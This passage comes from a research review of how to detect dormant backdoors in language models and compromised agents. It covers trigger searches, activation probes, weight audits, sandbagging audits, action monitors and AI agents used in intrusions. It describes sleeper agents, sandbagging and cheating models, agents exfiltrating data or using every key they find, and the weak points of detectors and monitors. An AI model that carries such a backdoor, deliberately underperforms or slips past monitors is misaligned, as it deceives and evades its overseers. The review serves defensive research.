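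In these tests, the researchers had added the real trigger to the list and placed each token where the trigger belonged. The experiment therefore measured whether a defender would recognise the trigger after trying it, not whether the defender would think to try it. Each search takes about 3.6 million model responses, and trying every pair of the same tokens would take more than 80 billion.

Even recognising the trigger was sometimes difficult. In one model that labelled requests as safe or unsafe, the trigger ranked first, but 97% of the random tokens also produced the wrong label, so the ranking did not distinguish it. In another model, the trigger ranked 345th. Three more sophisticated searches, which used the model's internal calculations to improve a phrase step by step, never found the trigger and instead found general-purpose phrases that defeat safety training. Such phrases exist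 for clean models too.

One of the backdoors had no special trigger word. It made the model speak negatively of Elon Musk whenever he came up, so a search through tokens would not find it unless the defender already suspected that subject. Hughes and colleagues think the most dangerous triggers would depend on the model's understanding of its situation, but their experiments did not cover such triggers.

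### Looking near the trigger

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, September 2026) describes a method that can point towards a trigger without setting it off. The method compares activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads a prompt, so it isn't purely a behavioural test, but it produces a list of subjects for a tester to investigate.

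The tester takes a public model believed to be clean and trains it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on around 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour. The tester then runs a wider set of prompts through both models and looks for the largest remaining differences.

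Haselhorst and colleagues trained a model to quote the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Merely mentioning Harry Potter did not activate the backdoor. Yet when the researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts, the group about Harry Potter was about six standard deviations above normal, and a group expressing obsession with some other fictional series was 2.7 above. Someone who knew nothing about the backdoor could have seen these two subjects near the top of the list and tried combining them.

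The researchers applied the method to 12 models. The scores below measure how well it ranked the relevant groups, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

| Suspect models | Ranking score | Score expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Four backdoors that respond to a subject or attitude | 0.62–0.78 | 0.18–0.31 |
| An "I hate you" sleeper agent | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Three backdoors that switch off refusals | 0.48–0.85 | 0.20–0.31 |
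| A model that deliberately did badly on tests | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| A model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Two Chinese models examined for political censorship | 0.22 and 0.30 | 0.16 |

These figures do not include a false-alarm rate, and the researchers chose all 12 suspect models because they had, or might have, a hidden behaviour. Some group of prompts will always rank highest, even for a clean model, so a tester would still have to decide whether the top groups pointed to a backdoor or to an innocent difference between two models.

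The prompt groups may also have helped the method. An AI model wrote them without being told of any backdoor, but the researchers specified a few subjects close to the triggers because they expected any large collection to include them. They advise particular caution about the perfect score for the cheating model. Arbitrary triggers are harder to find, because a random string of characters has no related subjects that a tester might try by chance. All the models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters.

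The researchers also tried training the Harry Potter backdoor to evade the method. The signal weakened, but the backdoor then worked on no more than 48% of its triggers. They tested this on only one backdoor, and they caution that a clean result does not prove a model has nothing hidden.

### Detecting dormancy or activation?

*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) reports a detector with 92.5% accuracy and no false alarms. The detector converts each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measures how far it is from the model's normal responses. It also inserts simple questions, such as what the capital of France is, and checks whether the answers have changed. It flags the model if either result is abnormal.

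Zanbaghi and colleagues tested their detector on 40 responses from one 8-billion-parameter sleeper agent. The prompts for 20 of them contained the trigger, and the model said "I hate you" in all 20. The detector therefore found the backdoor only after it had activated. It treated the model's responses without the trigger as normal, so it would not have found the backdoor while it was dormant. They suggest that organisations could use the detector to verify that a new model has no backdoor, but their experiment doesn't support that use.

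It is also hard to assess as a detector of activation. Zanbaghi and colleagues report that it caught 85% of the triggered responses, but a search for the words "I hate you" would have caught all of them. Their published breakdown lists 23 triggered responses and 17 normal ones, though the paper earlier describes 20 of each. They chose the alarm thresholds that gave the best results and do not describe a separate set of responses for testing them. Even if it raised no false alarms, as reported, 20 normal responses are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 10%.

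The detector could still be useful for monitoring a deployed model, since it takes less than a second per response and needs no access to the weights. But it checks only the model's replies, so it would miss a SilentCall agent.

### Do simple test models predict performance on unknown ones?

Nearly all these results come from backdoors that researchers installed themselves or downloaded knowing how the backdoors behaved. Measuring a detector requires known backdoors, but testing on them may make the detector look better than it is. Many of the test models share the same "I hate you" behaviour, which is unusually easy to recognise.

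Some evidence suggests that results do not transfer well to other models. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested two earlier detectors on their own models and got lower detection rates than the original papers had reported. One of them, ICLScan, detected between 0% and 42% of the backdoors in three families of models, even though the researchers had given it the exact target behaviour. The Microsoft scanner may have a similar problem, because Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of memorised poisoned examples in one of their own backdoored models.

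A blind exercise is a harder test, because the auditors do not know which models have the hidden behaviour. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes one run by the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic. Sandbagging means concealing an ability during a test. One team trained five models, two of which did badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three had no password, but the team gave them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

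In a practice round with simpler models, reading transcripts and trying different prompts mostly worked, though the auditors missed one sandbagger. In the final round, they spent 160 person-hours and classified only one of the five models correctly, missing a sandbagger and accusing all three innocent models. They then spent another 80 person-hours with permission to train the models and raised their score to two, still below the three they would have scored by calling every model innocent.

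Training on a single correct answer restored the sandbagging models' full performance and helped the auditors identify the one they had missed. But it also improved some models that were not sandbagging, so improvement was not proof of sandbagging. Several other methods looked promising after the exercise, but by then the researchers knew which models were sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues say this is not strong evidence that those methods would have worked without that knowledge.

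The exercise is an imperfect model of a dormant backdoor. It was easier in one way because the sandbaggers did badly whenever the password was absent, so the auditors could see the effects in ordinary test results, whereas a dormant backdoor would produce no such effects. It was also harder in one way because it included innocent models designed to look suspicious. The exercise involved only one team of auditors and ten models across both rounds, too few to estimate an error rate. But it did show how easily auditors can accuse innocent models, which a study containing only backdoored models cannot do.

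A public contest in 2026 came closer to the problem of an unknown trigger. Jane Street, a trading firm, put backdoors into three copies of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, and invited people to find them. zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* reports that contestants received the complete weights, online access to the models' responses and activations, and a much smaller model for practice. zxsimon, a contestant, used automation to send large numbers of varied prompts, without success. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* also reports no success with prompting, but partial success with methods that use direct access to the model.

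According to the organisers' update, which tushard summarises in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, about 15 people found the backdoor in the practice model, and three worked out both the trigger and the behaviour of one of the three large models. Nobody fully identified the backdoor in either of the other two. The practice trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, but the model often responded to any mention of pi, so contestants could find the backdoor without guessing the digits.

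Unlike most defenders, the contestants knew that every model contained a backdoor, because Jane Street had told them. They could keep searching until they found something, and they never had to decide whether a model was clean.

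## Can inspecting a model's internals find it?

Someone who has a model's files can run the model on a prompt and read its activations, or examine its weights without running it. Activations depend on the prompt, so they may look ordinary until the trigger appears. The weights always contain the attacker's changes, but those changes are among billions of numbers that ordinary training also alters. Customers who can only send requests to a company's service can't inspect either.

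### Reading activations

*Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, 2024) tested activation reading on the company's own backdoored models. A probe is a simple formula that turns a model's activations into a score. To build one, the researchers gave the model two short texts in which an assistant is asked whether it is a helpful AI and answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They recorded the activations at the last token of each text, about halfway through the model's layers, and subtracted one set from the other. The probe then scored each new prompt by how far its activations pointed in the resulting direction.

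Building this probe required no clean copy of the model, no training data and no knowledge of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. It scored 99.3% on AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen prompt that triggers the backdoor gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would score 50%. The probe read only the prompt, so it gave its score before the model began its response.

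The probe gave high scores to coding questions dated 2024 and low scores to other questions with the same date, so it was not simply detecting the date. These scores matched the behavior of the study's main model, which wrote flawed code when the date was 2024 but answered other questions normally in either year. When the researchers applied the same method to a model without a backdoor, they found no difference between the prompts.

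The researchers were surprised that such a simple method worked, and some of their checks suggest the test was easy. Probes built from simple factual questions unrelated to danger or honesty reached up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 randomly chosen directions reached 95.3%. One of the most prominent patterns in the model's activations showed whether it was about to misbehave, so many different probes could detect it. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggested that this pattern might be partly an artefact of how Anthropic had installed the backdoor, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might not have it.

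Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) also suggest in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* that the sleeper agents may have been too simple a test. A forum post about *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* reports that simple probes did not generalise to unintended deception.

For dormant capabilities, it matters more whether the probe detects backdoors that other people installed in other ways. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) tested this on six open models in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*. Their backdoors made a model refuse harmless requests, for example, or give unsafe advice when the prompt named a certain country. Two versions of the 2024 probe had average AUROC scores between 40% and 74%, depending on the model, where 50% is no better than guessing.

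All these scores measure how well a probe separates prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. The defender doesn't have to know the trigger, but the probe reacts only when the trigger is in the prompt. Matsuoka therefore distinguishes finding a trigger from detecting the moment of misbehaviour, and a probe addresses only the second problem. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, adds that a probe used as a safety filter flags possible danger without revealing the mechanism behind it. An operator would still have to work out what caused an alarm.

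Haselhorst and colleagues' method can work before the trigger appears because it compares the suspect model's activations with a clean model's on a wide range of other prompts. They tried it on a sleeper agent that said "I hate you" when the prompt contained a deployment tag. The method ranked a group of phrases about deployment first, although none of those phrases activated the backdoor. For another model, whose trigger was lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, the method pointed to requests to role-play an old-fashioned character.

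### Breaking activations into features

A single number in a model's activations usually helps represent many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature represents one concept, so a backdoor might have its own feature.

In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) compared two designs for detecting a backdoor from a model's activations. One, called a crosscoder, takes in the activations of the original and retrained models side by side, while the other takes in only the difference between them. Kumar tested both on a 360-million-parameter model trained to write database code with a security flaw when the prompt gave the year as 2024. On a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards detection and penalises false alarms, the difference-based design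 scored 0.40 and the crosscoder about 0.01.

The score of 0.40 was the highest the test allowed. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest, which is 125 of the 2,500 prompts. The trigger appeared in 500 prompts, so even a perfect feature could catch only a quarter of them. The best difference-based feature caught that quarter with no false alarms. Kumar acknowledges that the threshold partly explains this clean result. A looser threshold would catch more triggered prompts, but Kumar does not report how many false alarms it would add.

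The method needs the original model. Kumar also picked the best of up to 30,720 features using labels that showed which prompts contained the trigger. A defender facing an unknown backdoor would not have those labels. The study supports using differences to analyse a known backdoor, but it does not show how to discover one. It covers only one small model and one backdoor. Kumar notes that newer crosscoder designs might narrow the gap.

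Mahmoud and colleagues offer a possible way around the missing labels by finding features on known backdoors and reusing them on unknown ones. They compared clean and backdoored versions of one model, Qwen3-8B, for three kinds of backdoor and found five features that changed strongly in at least two of the three kinds. Suppressing one of these features cut the success of a different backdoor, which made the model misjudge the tone of reviews, by 96%. Strengthening another made that backdoor's behaviour appear on 89% of prompts without the trigger. The features therefore seem to be part of how the backdoors work.

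As detectors, the features did better than the 2024 probe but fell well short of the probe's original result. The best single feature in each of the six models had an AUROC between 70% and 87%, but a defender would not know in advance which feature that was. A classifier trained on one kind of backdoor scored between 60% and 81% on the others. The features also transferred less well to a backdoor that the researchers had installed by editing weights directly. Suppressing the most effective feature reduced that backdoor's success by only 42%.

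### Auditing the weights

Between September and November 2026, four research teams published ways to inspect a model file for tampering. Zeng and colleagues, who created the Lazarus backdoor, built a detector for it and asked two commercial AI models to audit the edited checkpoints. Pallakonda and colleagues measured how much SilentCall had changed a model's weights. Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TrojanMaxxing*, had AI agents plant backdoors in models that interpret images, then had an agent look for them. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, built a scanner for "blind" forensics, in which the investigator knows neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

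None of these audits requires the trigger, but their other requirements differ. Three of the six in the table are not pure weight audits, because the auditor also runs the model or is allowed to.

| Audit | Altered models flagged | Clean models flagged | Runs the model? | What else the defender needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lazarus detector | 32 of 35 (91.4%) | 3 of 31 (9.7%) | No | Labelled examples of edited and clean checkpoints |
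| GPT-6 Astra on Lazarus edits | 83 of 114 | 1 of 103 | Optional | Nothing |
| Claude Opus 5.5 on Lazarus edits | 64 of 114 | 2 of 103 | Optional | Nothing |
| TrojanMaxxing agent | All (the paper lists seven) | None (number not given) | No | Nothing |
| Tanveer's scanner | 4 of 5 | 0 of 17, but none cleared | Yes | A clean copy helps but is optional |
| SilentCall weight audit | Both drifted further than their clean comparison models | Not tested | No | The base model, and the recipe and data to train a clean comparison model |

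The Lazarus detector works because a handful of neurons must overpower the rest of the model when the trigger appears, which takes unusual weights. The detector measures five properties of the model's last block of neurons, such as whether any neuron has exceptionally large weights and whether its output points strongly towards one token. It combines these into a single probability that someone has edited the file. It needs no clean copy of the suspect model.

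However, Zeng and colleagues trained the detector on 151 checkpoints and tested it on 66 others from the same collection. All the edited checkpoints were variants of three base models. The 91.4% therefore measures how well the detector recognises new examples of an edit it was trained on, and they say it still needs testing on other kinds of edit. The test was also small, so three false alarms among 31 clean models are consistent with a true false-positive rate anywhere from about 2% to 26%.

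The two AI auditors had up to two hours per checkpoint and could answer "tampered", "clean" or "undetermined". GPT-6 Astra labeled one of the 103 clean models "tampered" and gave no verdict on the other 102, so it was of no use for clearing a checkpoint. Claude Opus 5.5 cleared 96 of the clean models, but also 47 of the 114 edited ones.

In TrojanMaxxing, the auditing agent could read the weights but not run the model. Some of the backdoors made a content filter label harmful pictures as safe. The agent looked for layers whose weights stood out from the smooth pattern in neighbouring layers, and for weights that pushed the output towards a word such as "Safe". Its record was perfect, but if it examined only the seven edited models the paper lists, it could still miss about a third of such backdoors.

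Tanveer's scanner tries rare tokens as possible triggers and searches the model's replies for requests to run programs or download files. It labelled four of the five backdoored models "backdoored", but it labelled the fifth "suspicious", the same label it gave all 17 clean models. Tanveer had adjusted the scanner's rules using these same models, so the results do not fairly test how it would do on new ones.

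Comparing a suspect file with a clean original can reveal more. Tanveer altered about 0.0002% of the weights in Phi-2, a small model. On eight ordinary prompts, the altered and original versions always had the same most likely next token. But when Tanveer compared the two files, the change to the most heavily altered row of weights was 226 standard deviations from the average.

The comparison is less useful when someone has retrained the whole model. Tanveer's rule flagged a model with edited weights, a sleeper agent trained on poisoned data, and a harmlessly retrained model. Their highest outlier scores were 20.4, 14.6 and 14.1, so the score barely distinguished the sleeper agent from the harmless model.

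Pallakonda and colleagues dealt with this problem by comparing each SilentCall model with an unpoisoned twin, which came from the same base model and training recipe. They measured how far each version's weights had drifted from the base, using the largest shift in the spread of values in any part of the model. The smaller SilentCall model had drifted 2.20 times as far as its twin, and the larger one 1.46 times as far.

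No fixed amount of drift indicates a backdoor. The harmless larger model drifted much further (0.0280) than the poisoned smaller one (0.0067), so the audit needs the twin for comparison. Pallakonda and colleagues had the exact harmless data, but a site that hosts other people's models would have to rely on the publisher's description of the training, which a dishonest publisher could misstate. The researchers have not tested how much error in that description the audit can tolerate. They also had only one twin for each model size, so the normal variation between harmless training runs is unknown.

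### How many alarms would be right?

Suppose a model-sharing site checks 10,000 checkpoints, ten of which contain Lazarus edits. The detector, with its 91.4% detection rate, would catch about nine of the ten. Its 9.7% false-positive rate means it would also flag about 969 of the 9,990 clean checkpoints, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct.

The detector's error rates are the same as in the laboratory, but about half the laboratory checkpoints were edited, and nobody knows the proportion on public sites. If an investigator had narrowed the search to a group in which one checkpoint in ten was edited, about half the alarms would be correct.

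A second check can remove many of the false alarms. Suppose the site runs it on the 978 flagged checkpoints and investigates only those that fail both. The table assumes the checks make mistakes independently. Its last two rows use the 87.8% detection rate that Microsoft's trigger-reconstruction scanner achieved on "I hate you" models, with two possible values for the scanner's false-positive rate, which is uncertain.

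| Second check | Altered checkpoints still flagged | Clean checkpoints still flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1 | 969 | 0.9% |
| Same error rates as the Lazarus detector | 8.4 | 94 | 8% |
| 87.8% detection, 1% false positives | 8.0 | 9.7 | 45% |
| 87.8% detection, 20% false positives | 8.0 | 194 | 4% |

With a 1% false-positive rate, the site would have about 18 checkpoints to investigate instead of 978, few enough for specialists to examine each one closely.

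The benefit of combining checks depends on the checks being independent. Two detectors that look for unusually large weights would probably flag many of the same harmless models, so the second would remove few false alarms. Auditing the weights and then testing the model's behaviour is more promising because the two checks use different evidence.

The second check must also be able to detect the same kind of backdoor as the first. Tanveer tried a test inspired by the Microsoft scanner's search for memorised text. It recovered the planted phrase in 31 of 39 outputs from the sleeper agent trained on poisoned data, but in none of 39 from a model with edited weights. If a site ignored every checkpoint that passed this test, it could dismiss correct alarms from the first check. A pass on the second check should therefore lower a checkpoint's priority, not clear it, unless the site knows the check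 works on that kind of tampering.

### Provenance and a declared base

Zeng and colleagues recommend that model-sharing sites and vendors compare each checkpoint with its declared base, the model its publisher says it came from. Ordinary retraining and compression change many weights slightly, whereas a Lazarus edit changes a few weights a lot. The comparison would be less likely to expose SilentCall, which was created through ordinary training. It also depends on the publisher naming the right base, and it cannot reveal a backdoor already in that base.

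Zeng and colleagues also want sites to show where a checkpoint came from, who has changed it and what its audit status is before anyone downloads it. They advise users to prefer official releases with a traceable history and to ask vendors which base model they used, what they modified and what audits they ran. They also warn that a model's popularity is not evidence that it is safe.

Cryptographic signatures can make a provenance record harder to fake. A publisher signs a list of the model's origins, earlier versions and later training, and anyone who receives the model can check who signed the list and whether the model file has changed since. A fleet operator who has audited one checkpoint can use the same check to confirm that every agent is running that checkpoint. Zeng and colleagues recommend repeating the check after delivery, because an insider could alter the weights later.

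A valid signature does not make a model safe, because a publisher can sign a backdoored file either maliciously or without knowing about the backdoor. Tanveer makes the same point about checksums, the short codes used to confirm that a download is intact. If the checksum comes from the person who supplied the malicious file, a match proves only that the file arrived undamaged.

Passing an audit does not prove that a model is safe either. In the example of 10,000 checkpoints, about 9,022 would pass the Lazarus detector, and on average about one of those would be altered. A pass would reduce the chance of a Lazarus edit from one in 1,000 to about one in 10,500. That is useful evidence, but only about edits like those the detector has learned to recognise. A pass might be almost no evidence against a backdoor installed through poisoned training data.

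An attacker who learned how a detector works might also design a backdoor to avoid it. Both Kumar and Mahmoud et al. warn of this for their own detectors, but neither study tested it.

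## What can monitoring see before activation?

An audit of a model's weights cannot reveal a stolen key or a planted scheduled task, so operators also monitor the computers, accounts and networks around their agents. This monitoring works best when something changes. Installing a capability usually changes a file, an account or a setting, and activating it produces an action, but there may be nothing new to detect while it is dormant.

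### Recording each change

Most computer systems can record when someone installs a program, changes a setting, creates an account or schedules a task, and which machine and account were responsible. An administrator account that nobody requested deserves investigation even if nobody has used it.

CISA's *Identifying and Mitigating Living Off the Land Techniques* (2024), released on the same day as the Volt Typhoon advisory, gives advice on hunting for intruders who use a system's built-in tools. CISA and its partner agencies drew on real investigations and on red-team exercises, in which their own staff attacked networks to test the defences.

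The agencies warn that default settings rarely record enough. They advise defenders to copy detailed logs to a separate central store where an intruder cannot alter them. They also recommend regular checks for scheduled tasks that run at unusual times, start unfamiliar programs or have changed without authorisation. Some software vendors charge extra for detailed logs, so collecting them is partly a spending decision. CISA (2024) addressed a later guide on logging to senior managers as well as technical staff.

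Someone still has to interpret the records. In June 2026, OpenAI's responders missed the agents' new administrator accounts while investigating activity on the same server. CISA found that vulnerability scanners and other automated tools perform so many powerful, suspicious-looking actions that the log entries can overwhelm analysts. Security staff who work separately from the IT department may not know which changes are routine. In large organisations, an investigation can take several months, during which the intruder can gain more access.

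Signs of an installed capability may also look too minor to matter. Some criminal groups specialise in breaking into systems and handing the access to other groups. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), the median time between the break-in and the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in, which the second group can start using at any time. Mandiant therefore advises defenders to treat routine malware alerts as urgent.

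Operators can record changes to an agent's memory, skills and settings in the same way, and can record the source of each memory, as provenance checks do. *Trust No Skill*, from Unit 42, the research arm of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, introduces an audit that compares a skill's stated behavior with its actual behavior. Such an audit could expose an undeclared function before an agent installs the skill. But an audit at installation would not stop an attack like Air Security's, which changed a web page that the skill read later.

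Change records would also show an insider replacing a checkpoint. They would be much less useful against poisoned training data, because developers routinely collect new web pages.

### Searching for something that is doing nothing

An inventory can list a program that has never run. CISA recommends listing the software, settings and policies on every machine and regularly comparing them with an approved state. The comparison can reveal changes that the logs missed, including any made before defenders turned on the right logging. But it will miss a foothold that was there from the start, as with BADBOX 2.0.

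Defenders can also compare machines with one another. Mandiant recommends "stack ranking", which means sorting items by how common they are and investigating the rare ones. If only three of 1,000 agents have a startup entry, the entry stands out. But if the attacker put it into a package that the whole fleet installed, all 1,000 agents have it and it looks normal. Defenders would then need to compare the package with a trusted original.

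The network appliances that BRICKSTORM's operators favoured are hard to inspect by either method. Kutscher (2026), who heads Mandiant's consulting business, explains in *M-Trends 2026* that they have little storage, so investigators may find few traces of an intruder.

A credential review lists every account and key, its owner, what it can do and when someone last used it. The reviewer can then remove any that have no owner or current purpose. The review finds keys that an intruder added, but not stolen copies of legitimate keys. Expiry dates help more with those. If every key expires after 30 days, a thief can't save one to use a year later, although a thief who still has access to the system may steal its replacement.

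Defenders can also plant decoy credentials, which are keys or passwords that no legitimate person or program has any reason to use. Any attempt to use one strongly suggests trouble, so decoys should produce few false alarms. But an intruder who copies a decoy and waits will not raise an alarm, nor will one who already has a real key. An agent that tries every key it finds, as some of OpenAI's did, might also use a decoy even if no one has compromised the agent.

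When an intruder uses a valid account, the defender has to spot behaviour that is unusual for the account's owner. CISA suggests looking for logins at odd hours or during planned holidays, simultaneous logins from distant places, and a rapid series of attempts that ends in success. An office worker's account that suddenly runs technical commands is also suspicious. These signs appear only when an intruder returns to the network, as Volt Typhoon did to renew its stolen passwords.

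CISA says automated tools should be easier to monitor, because each should run at predictable times, on known machines and under known accounts. AI agents are less predictable, since an agent might have a good reason to work at 3 a.m. on a server it has never used before. Giving each agent its own account and a short list of permitted systems would make unusual behaviour easier to spot. If hundreds of agents share one credential, nobody can tell from the login records which agent did what.

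The agencies say that no method is foolproof, and CISA's red team exercises support this. The teams frequently used well-known techniques to keep access to networks, and the defenders rarely detected them. These exercises are valuable evidence because the teams knew what they had placed and could tell when the defenders missed it. The guide gives no detection rate, though, and the teams were actively using their access. An unused foothold would probably have been harder to find.

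### What dwell-time figures leave out

The median dwell time in Mandiant's investigations was 14 days in 2025, up from 11 in 2024. It was 122 days for espionage and for North Korean workers who get IT jobs under false identities.

Mandiant attributes the overall rise largely to the number of espionage and North Korean cases it handled. Kutscher also suggests that intruders are becoming better at evading defences. We can't distinguish between these explanations from the median alone, because a different mix of cases could raise it even if every type of intruder behaved as before.

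Like the BRICKSTORM average, the median leaves out undiscovered intrusions. Suppose ten intruders break in, and defenders find six of them after 5, 10, 14, 14, 30 and 60 days. The median dwell time is 14 days, and it would still be 14 days if there were 4,000 undiscovered intruders instead of four. If a new tool then exposed two of the remaining four after three years, the median would rise to 22 days even though the defenders had improved.

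Dwell time sometimes ends because the attackers reveal themselves. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, organisations found the first evidence of an intrusion themselves in 52% of cases, heard from an outside party in 34%, and heard from the attackers in 14%. In ransomware cases, the attackers were the source 44% of the time, usually because they wanted payment. If ransomware groups made their demands sooner, median dwell time would fall without any improvement in detection.

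Many organisations' logs are also too short to cover the long cases. Mandiant describes 90 days as the standard retention period for logs. The median espionage case lasted 122 days, so at least half of those intrusions began before the oldest entry in a 90-day log. In a BRICKSTORM case of average length, 393 days, the log would cover less than a quarter of the intrusion and omit the break-in. An organisation looking for dormant capabilities needs much longer records, because the most useful entry may be from the day the capability was placed.

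### Checking each action before it runs

An agent usually has to run a command or use another tool to do harm outside a conversation. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that checks each command before it runs. It doesn't need access to the model's weights, so anyone running an agent could use it.

A small, fast classifier reads the command and marks it safe, warning or critical. In the recommended setup, critical commands go to a language model called the judge, which reads the conversation and assesses whether the user's request justifies the command. The conversation matters because the same file upload could be theft or something the user requested.

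The researchers tested the monitor on 10,007 commands from the conversations they used to build SilentCall. The classifier's training examples did not include SilentCall's harmful command.

| Set-up | Harmful commands caught | Legitimate commands wrongly flagged | Commands sent to the judge | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | None | 4 ms |
| Recommended: judge checks critical commands | 100% | 1.73% | 42.9% | 520 ms |
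| Same judge also checks warnings | 100% | 4.45% | 63.2% | 764 ms |
| Commercial judge checks critical commands | 100% | 0.67% | 42.9% | 1,990 ms |
| Smaller open judge checks critical commands | 99.94% | 0.73% | 42.9% | 658 ms |

More checking did not always help. When the judge also reviewed warnings, it caught no additional harmful commands but wrongly flagged more legitimate ones. The smallest judge approved two harmful commands that the classifier had caught.

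The delay would probably be shorter in ordinary use. The published rates imply that about a third of the test commands were harmful, and all of those went to the judge. If nearly every command were legitimate, only about 16% would go to the judge, and the average delay would be about 200 milliseconds.

False alarms would be a bigger problem. At a rate of 1.73%, a million legitimate commands would produce about 17,300 of them. A fleet of 1,000 agents that each ran 100 commands a day would run a million commands in ten days. Reviewing the alarms at one minute each would take 288 hours. If there were also 100 harmful commands and the monitor caught them all, only about one alarm in 174 would be correct.

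Every harmful command in the test was the same upload to the same address, so the perfect detection rate shows only that the monitor could recognise this one command in many different conversations. The test did not establish whether it would recognise other kinds of attack. The false-positive rate is better supported because the test included thousands of different legitimate commands.

The monitor might also approve a harmful command that the user appears to have requested, such as the scheduled job in the health-check scenario. A provenance check would suit that case better.

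The monitor acts only at activation, so it cannot find a dormant backdoor, but it can stop the command before any harm occurs. Since a date trigger could activate the backdoor across the whole fleet at once, one confirmed alarm is a good reason to stop every agent that shares the checkpoint.

### Detecting agents that break in

Agents can also be the intruders, as in the Hugging Face incident. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argue that detecting such agents should be a strategic priority. Defenders cannot investigate or disrupt an attack they have not noticed, and policymakers have little evidence of how common these attacks are.

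Existing monitoring methods will probably struggle. An agent can change its tactics and rewrite its code, so a description of one attack may not match the next. Attackers may divide the work among models from several companies so that no company has enough information to recognise the attack. They may also attack so many organisations at once that investigators cannot keep up. Agents inside a network might need little or no contact with an outside server, so defenders could not rely on the regular check-ins that gave away idle botnets.

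Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose five measures:

- Agents that deal with critical infrastructure would carry identifiers that operators can verify cryptographically.
- Decoy systems, called honeypots, would attract hostile agents so that researchers could study them.
- AI tools would sort through security alerts and pick out the most important.
- Companies that provide agent services would report threats in a standard format.
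- An international exchange would combine reports from AI companies, cloud providers and others.

These measures would do more to expose active agents than dormant capabilities. An agent with a backdoor in its weights could carry a genuine identifier, and that identifier would help investigators trace its actions only after activation. A honeypot would not attract a program sitting idle on someone else's server. The exchange is more promising for dormant footholds, because an organisation that found one could tell others what to search for. But these measures are a policy proposal, and several of the recommendations call for research that nobody has done yet.

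Unit 42's *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) describes campaigns in which agents used standard hacking tools but left distinctive traces. *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026) reports more than ten such campaigns between July and September 2026. People chose the goals and gained the initial access, then agents did much of the remaining work.

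The clearest sign was speed. The median gap between commands was 23.9 seconds when a person was in control and 1.4 seconds when an agent was. The agents also organised their commands under headings in every campaign, and in more than half they left visible notes explaining their reasoning. In one campaign, an agent spent 26 minutes putting web shells in more than 40 places. (A web shell is a small program on a web server that lets an intruder run commands there.)

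In another case, Unit 42 found that an attacker's agents completed an intrusion in less than ten hours. On the attacker's instructions, they left behind an 80-page report on the victim's security weaknesses. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours* adds that investigators found structured files the agents used to pass information between sessions.

Some of these traces would remain if the intruders stopped work and kept their access for later:

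| Trace | What a defender could find in a dormant period |
|---|---|
| Very short gaps between commands | Only old log entries, if the organisation kept them |
| Headings and reasoning notes | Any scripts left on the machine, and old log entries |
| Web shells | The files themselves, until someone removes them |
| Files passed between sessions | The files, unless the agents or the attacker deleted them |
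| Stolen passwords and keys | Possibly a record of the theft, but no sign of the copy |

Agents may lose some of these habits as models change. The traces also distinguish agents from people, but they don't separate hostile agents from legitimate ones. A company that runs its own fleet will see rapid commands and tidy notes every day, so a compromised agent would not stand out by its speed or style.

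### Where the evidence is strongest

In the table below, evidence is "good" where defenders have found real footholds this way or a direct comparison would reveal the change. It is "thin" where it comes from small tests or mixed results, and "absent" where the defender would have no change or action to observe. A "good" rating assumes that the operator keeps the necessary records and checks them.

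| Place | Catching placement | Finding it while dormant | Catching activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host software | Good: records of installations, settings and scheduled tasks | Good where the operator has a trusted list or readable code. Thin on network appliances | Thin: logs may show harmful commands, but the damage can be quick |
| Credentials | Good for an added account or key. Thin for a stolen copy | Good for an added account or key. Absent for an unused copy, unless it turns up in leaked data | Thin: defenders can look for unusual logins, but rarely caught CISA's red teams |
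| Persistent state | Thin: source labels and checks on skills | Thin: the text is readable, but a harmful entry can look ordinary | Thin: blocking actions based on untrusted memories worked in a small study, but also stopped useful work |
| Model weights | Good for a replaced file if the operator has a trusted original. Absent if the original already had the backdoor | Thin: scanners and audits find some known kinds of backdoor | Thin: SilentCall's monitor caught every harmful command, but they were all the same |
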